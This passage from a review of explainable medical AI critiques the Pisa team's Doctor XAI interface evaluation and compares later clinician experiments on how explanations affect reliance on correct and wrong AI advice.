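To check whether the new interface was better, Panigutti and colleagues did a heuristic evaluation, in which a small group of evaluators judges an interface against a list of usability rules. They used Jakob Nielsen's ten rules, which include keeping users informed about what the system is doing and using language they know. Ten members of the team tried both interfaces with different patients. They left out the three rules on preventing errors, helping users recover from errors, and providing documentation, because the prototypes had no documentation and too few functions for anyone to make a mistake. Nielsen's rules don't address accepting a wrong prediction, which is the mistake that matters most in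 a clinic.

The team concluded that the new interface was more usable, but they report comments and no scores, and only two of the comments clearly favour the new version. Evaluators found it clearer and better organised, and easier to use because it revealed the patient's information in stages. They thought both versions looked equally good. One evaluator had trouble finding the button that leads back to the top of the page.

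The evaluators belonged to the team, so they had a stake in the redesign and probably knew which version was new. They also had no medical background, so they could not judge whether the sentence in the third step makes sense to a nurse or helps with a real patient. One of them found the terminology too technical, which the team wrote was to be expected. The team concedes that a fuller assessment with healthcare professionals may be necessary to learn how the new interface affects trust and decisions. That assessment would need to measure more than ease of use, since an explanation that is easier to read could also make wrong advice easier to accept.

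### How far was this co-design?

The paper's title describes the work as co-design, which the team defines as involving end-users "as active participants in the design process". The healthcare workers had a smaller role than that suggests. They took part once, online, and commented on a finished prototype. The researchers then decided which comments to act on and how, and they do not report showing the participants the result. "User testing followed by a redesign" would be more accurate, although the team does call this the first cycle of a longer process.

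Panigutti and colleagues did not involve users in developing the explanation method itself because, they write, developing such a method is "an extremely technical endeavor". That is a fair reason for not asking nurses to design a decision tree, but a weaker one for not asking them what an explanation should contain. Clinicians need no mathematics to say whether a list of present and absent diagnoses is useful or whether something else would be better.

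Asking participants earlier might also have saved work. They asked for a measure of uncertainty and for the time between visits, but these requests concerned the network and the explanation method, which the team had already built. The team similarly notes that repeated rounds of design can uncover technical requirements for later versions. This lesson also fits their criticism of developers who design explanations for themselves.

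The Pisa team consulted healthcare workers only after building the prototype, and showed them one explanation technique. Van Dort reviewed 11 studies in this area and found four that had involved users at several stages, from before the design began to the testing of prototypes, and had tested different explanation techniques with them.

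## Later experiments with clinicians: does the result hold, and what if the advice is wrong?

The Pisa team tested a small group, mostly nurses, and gave them only correct advice. Other researchers have since run experiments with doctors and sonographers, and several of these included wrong advice. Their results conflict, even on the basic finding that people follow advice more when it comes with an explanation.

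### The influence of explained advice

A 2023 experiment went against the Pisa finding. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of two drugs for a series of patients. For some patients they also saw the doses other doctors had chosen, for some an AI system's suggestion, and for some the suggestion with a simple explanation of how important each piece of patient data had been. The AI system's suggestions strongly influenced the doses, but adding an explanation did not increase that influence.

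The results may disagree because the unexplained suggestions gave people different amounts of information. A bare "yes" gave the Pisa participants little information, and more than half of them ignored it in 2022. Doctors can compare a suggested dose directly with the one they already have in mind. If the suggestion alone changes people's decisions a lot, an explanation has less to add.

The explanations' influence on the intensive care doctors' prescriptions was unrelated to how useful the doctors said the explanations were. This fits the Pisa result, where behaviour changed but questionnaire answers did not. It is also a reason to be cautious about studies that only ask clinicians what they think of an explanation.

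The clearest support for the Pisa finding comes from *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025). Its 63 participants were surgeons and physicians who had experience of prescribing blood products before surgery. They made a decision about each case, saw the system's advice and decided again, so the researchers could calculate the weight of advice. The advice came in three formats, with six cases in each: the result alone, the result with SHAP, and the result with SHAP and an explanation in clinical terms. SHAP is a method that scores how much each input contributed to a prediction. The mean weight of advice rose with each addition, whatever the doctors' seniority:

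| Participants | Result alone | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical explanation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents (doctors in training) | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.004 |
| Fellows (doctors in further specialist training) | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.135 |
| Faculty (senior doctors) | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.001 |

SHAP alone had little effect in some groups. In the surgical departments, the weight clinicians gave the advice rose from 0.48 to 0.50 with SHAP and to 0.58 when the clinical explanation was added, differences that could easily be due to chance. In the emergency department, it rose from 0.43 to 0.69 with SHAP and to 0.83 with the clinical explanation. Panigutti and colleagues had suspected that explanations designed for developers suit healthcare workers badly. The extra gain from clinical wording is better evidence for this than their own correlations, because the same people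 saw both kinds of explanation.

Unlike the Pisa participants, these doctors also reported more trust when they got more explanation. Their desire to use the system frequently, rated out of 5, rose from 2.97 to 3.63 with SHAP and 4.08 with the clinical explanation. Their usability scores, out of 100, rose from 60 to 69 to 73. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* reports a similar result. It compares three kinds of explanation, including rules like those of Doctor XAI, for a model that uses records over time to predict whether a patient will deteriorate. Clinicians understood all three kinds, and all three increased their trust in the model. The lack of an increase in trust in Pisa may therefore be due more to a small sample and a cluttered screen than to explanations in general.

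The blood-product researchers compared acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability, none of which depends on whether the advice was good. A senior doctor whose weight of advice doubles makes better decisions only if the system's advice is more accurate than the doctor's own judgment. The experiment therefore strengthens the Pisa result but leaves its main question unanswered, which is whether explanations improve decisions.

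### Measuring whether people were right to follow

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, proposed a measure that does take the quality of the advice into account. They asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images of the head. The participants assessed 65 images at each of three stages, at least a day apart. They worked first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with both the estimate and an explanation. The explanation matched regions of the image with similar regions in images from the model's training data.

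Let I be a person's initial estimate, F the final one, A the advice and T the true age. The person relied on the advice if the final estimate is closer to it than the initial one was:

|F − A| < |I − A|.

The advice deserved reliance if it was closer to the truth than the person's own initial estimate:

|A − T| < |I − T|.

Reliance is appropriate when people move towards advice that was better than their own estimate, or don't move towards advice that was worse. Moving towards worse advice is over-reliance, and failing to move towards better advice is under-reliance. Suppose a fetus is 30 weeks old and a sonographer estimates 27. If the model's estimate is 29, moving to 28 is appropriate and staying at 27 is under-reliance. If the model's estimate is 25, moving to 26 is over-reliance.

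Nicolson and colleagues also keep the sign when they calculate the weight of advice, so a move away from the advice gives a negative number, unlike in the Pisa formula.

The model's estimates reduced the participants' average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding explanations reduced it to 14.3, which is not a significant change. The weight of advice rose from 0.65 to 0.71 and the share of appropriate reliance from 65.8% to 69.2%, but neither change was significant. Reported trust stayed the same or fell slightly. This seems to contradict the Pisa finding, but ten people are too few to rule out a modest effect. As with the drug doses, the advice was a number, and people already gave it a lot of weight without an explanation.

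The new measure also has a weakness, because someone who adopted the model's estimate every time would score well. The model's average error was only 9.4 days, so its estimate was probably better than the participant's own for most images. Two participants agreed with the model on every image at both stages. Judgement can be distinguished from blanket acceptance only on the images where the model did worse than the person, and participants had fewer chances to go wrong on those.

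The differences between the ten people are more interesting than the averages. With explanations, six became more accurate, by up to 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, by up to 4.6. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, and that person wrote that the explanations had improved their trust and understanding. Another's fell from 97% to 69%, and that person said the explanations had made them "lose interest in what the algorithm thought". Neither age, experience nor prior opinion of AI predicted who would benefit. People who found the explanations helpful did tend to improve. The intensive care doctors' answers had suggested otherwise, but with ten people, a few individuals can produce such a correlation. The Pisa medians could hide the same kind of split.

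### Wrong advice with a convincing explanation

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, built wrong advice into their experiment. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had training in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant assessed 80 X-rays with an AI system that suggested a finding for each one, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. The suggestion came alone for 20 images, with a heat map marking the regions that influenced the model's suggestion for 20, with a written explanation for 20, and with both for 20. Three radiologists had rated how factually correct each explanation was.

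The four formats led to about the same accuracy over all the images. But when the advice was wrong, participants with written explanations were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those with heat maps and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. Written explanations did the most harm when they were comparatively correct but the advice was wrong. In those cases, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the system than when they had no explanation.

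A correct explanation can accompany a wrong suggestion. For example, a text can correctly locate a real shadow in the lung but attribute it to the wrong disease. Doctor XAI's explanations seem especially prone to this because they name diagnoses that are present in the patient's record or absent from it, which remains true even if the predicted heart attack never happens. A nurse who checks the explanation against the record will find that it is right. To discover the error, the nurse would have to judge whether those diagnoses are good reasons for the prediction, which takes more expertise than checking the record.

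Participants liked the written explanations best. More than three quarters ranked them first or second of the four formats, and they thought the system was less accurate with heat maps than with text, although the same model made all the suggestions. The Pisa team rewrote its explanation in plainer sentences because users asked for them. Kayser and colleagues' results suggest that users' preferences are a poor guide to safety here, but also that showing the evidence next to the text helps. The redesigned Pisa screen does this with its timeline, if the doctor opens it.

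The largest of these experiments found a different result for doctors. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians on photographs of skin. *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account by the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI. Participants saw the AI system's prediction with a confidence level alone, a heat map, similar images, or an explanation written by a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots.

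The lay people had to say whether a mole was a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Each judged twelve images, and the system was right about ten. Their accuracy changed as follows, in percentage points:

| What accompanied the prediction | When the system was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence level only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
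| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Every kind of explanation increased both the gain from correct advice and the loss from wrong advice, and the written one increased them most. So how helpful explanations appear in an experiment depends heavily on how often the advice is wrong. With ten of the twelve predictions correct, the average gain was 7.7 points with the written explanation and 4.8 with the bare prediction. If people had reacted the same way to a system that was wrong half the time, they would have lost an average of 3.9 points with the written explanation and 3.0 with the bare prediction. An experiment with only correct advice, like the two in Pisa, can measure only the gain.

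The physicians had the harder task of naming the disease from a photograph alone, with no list of options. Their first choice was right 11.5% of the time without AI and about a third of the time with it. Wrong AI predictions barely affected their accuracy in any format, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protects doctors from bad advice.

The results don't fully support this conclusion. Participants were right only 11.5% of the time without help, so their accuracy had little room to fall. Accuracy also misses most of the over-reliance that could occur in such a group. A doctor who replaces their own wrong diagnosis with the system's wrong diagnosis has followed bad advice, but scores zero both times, and this could have happened often. The doctors and students in Kayser and colleagues' study only had to accept or reject a suggested finding. They had much more room to go wrong,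 and did so when given written explanations.

Xu and colleagues give a second piece of evidence that expertise is protective. They gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students and found more "deferential" participants, defined as people who gave right answers only when the system was right, than among the physicians. But each participant saw only two or three images on which the system was wrong, and someone who ignored the system but failed to recognise those diseases would also count as deferential. The measure therefore mixes deference with lack of skill. The same problem affects their finding that deferential participants had done worse before they saw any advice.

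Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, overstates one result when it reports that clinicians performed best with only a prediction and no explanation. The bare prediction raised the physicians' accuracy by 25.8 points, against 17.7 for the written explanation, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.268). One advantage of the written explanation was that the physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better than when they worked without AI, so they had a better sense of when they might be wrong. The Pisa team recorded only how much confidence changed, not whether it changed in the right cases.

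The experiment also varied the order of events, with half of the groups answering before they saw the AI system's prediction and the other half seeing it straight away. Final accuracy was about the same, but among physicians who received written explanations, the share of deferential participants was 19 percentage points higher when the prediction came first. This is directly relevant to the redesigned Pisa interface, which also shows the prediction first. However, the evidence is weak because dividing 153 physicians among eight combinations of format and order leaves about 19 in each, so a 19-point difference amounts to three or four people.

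Specialists may get more from explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases each from a scan and a short description. One group worked alone. The others received output from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a short answer with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. Radiologists who read the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who got the short answer. *Dermatologist like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis* reports a smaller benefit of the same kind for dermatologists, 2.8 points.

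Spitzer and colleagues' figures give little support to their view that the reasoning helped radiologists catch the model's mistakes. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, 30.4% of answers in the step-by-step group repeated the wrong diagnosis, compared with 30.6% in the short-answer group. Part of the step-by-step group's advantage may be that GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step, in 80% of cases against 75%. The advantage remained after a statistical correction for this, but it disappeared when the team looked only at cases where all three forms were equally right or equally wrong. As they point out, that comparison leaves out the cases in which the model's help made the most difference.

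The list of five diagnoses had a much worse effect. Doctors use such lists to keep considering alternatives, but when the first diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, 80% of the answers repeated that diagnosis. These percentages come from only a few cases. They also count radiologists who would have made the same mistake alone as following the model, because nobody gave an answer before seeing its output. But that alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 30% and 80%. When the advice is wrong, the form of an explanation may matter more than whether there is one.

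### What the tests leave out

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies in which at least 30 clinicians used an AI system. Thirteen of these compared clinicians' performance with and without explanations. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. Results for trust and similar attitudes were also mixed, with an increase in four studies, a decrease in three and no change in three. Some of the decreases were desirable, because in two studies clinicians trusted the system less when it explained wrong advice, as they should if explanations help calibrate trust. In three others, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. There is therefore some evidence for both of the Pisa team's initial expectations.

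Suh and colleagues found that papers on explainable AI still rarely include tests with users. Medicine now has enough of these tests to compare, though many are small. For their review, Jackson and colleagues read 760 articles in full and excluded 222 because they had too few participants. The first Pisa experiment had 28 participants, which would also have been too few.

Thirteen of the 45 studies analysed right and wrong advice separately, but only two measured how often clinicians agreed with wrong advice. Most of the others measured accuracy, which can hide over-reliance, as it may have with the skin photographs. Only five studies measured attitudes, decisions and performance together. The Pisa team measured attitudes and decisions but not performance.

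The range of tasks and people is also narrow. In 36 studies the task was diagnosis, and in 29 the material was images or video. Doctor AI predicts a future event from a list of past diagnoses, so a clinician cannot confirm the heart attack by looking at the record, as a radiologist can check a diagnosis by looking at the scan again. Only three studies included nurses, who made up most of the Pisa sample. The less familiar Pisa participants were with the task, the more they followed unexplained advice, and Jackson and colleagues found two studies in which experts were less likely than others to follow wrong advice. Nurses who assess the risk of a heart attack might therefore be more vulnerable to wrong advice than the doctors in most of these experiments, but there is too little evidence on nurses to tell.

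Almost all the studies were also brief and artificial. In twelve, the researchers made up the AI system's advice. Only one followed clinicians over time, and none told them afterwards how well they had done, so they had little chance to learn when to trust the system. Only two took place in real clinical settings. In hospital trials that Jackson and colleagues cite as background, clinicians tended to reject recommendations that conflicted with their own first judgement, so patients fared no better. The Pisa team saw the same failure to use advice when its system gave suggestions without explanations.
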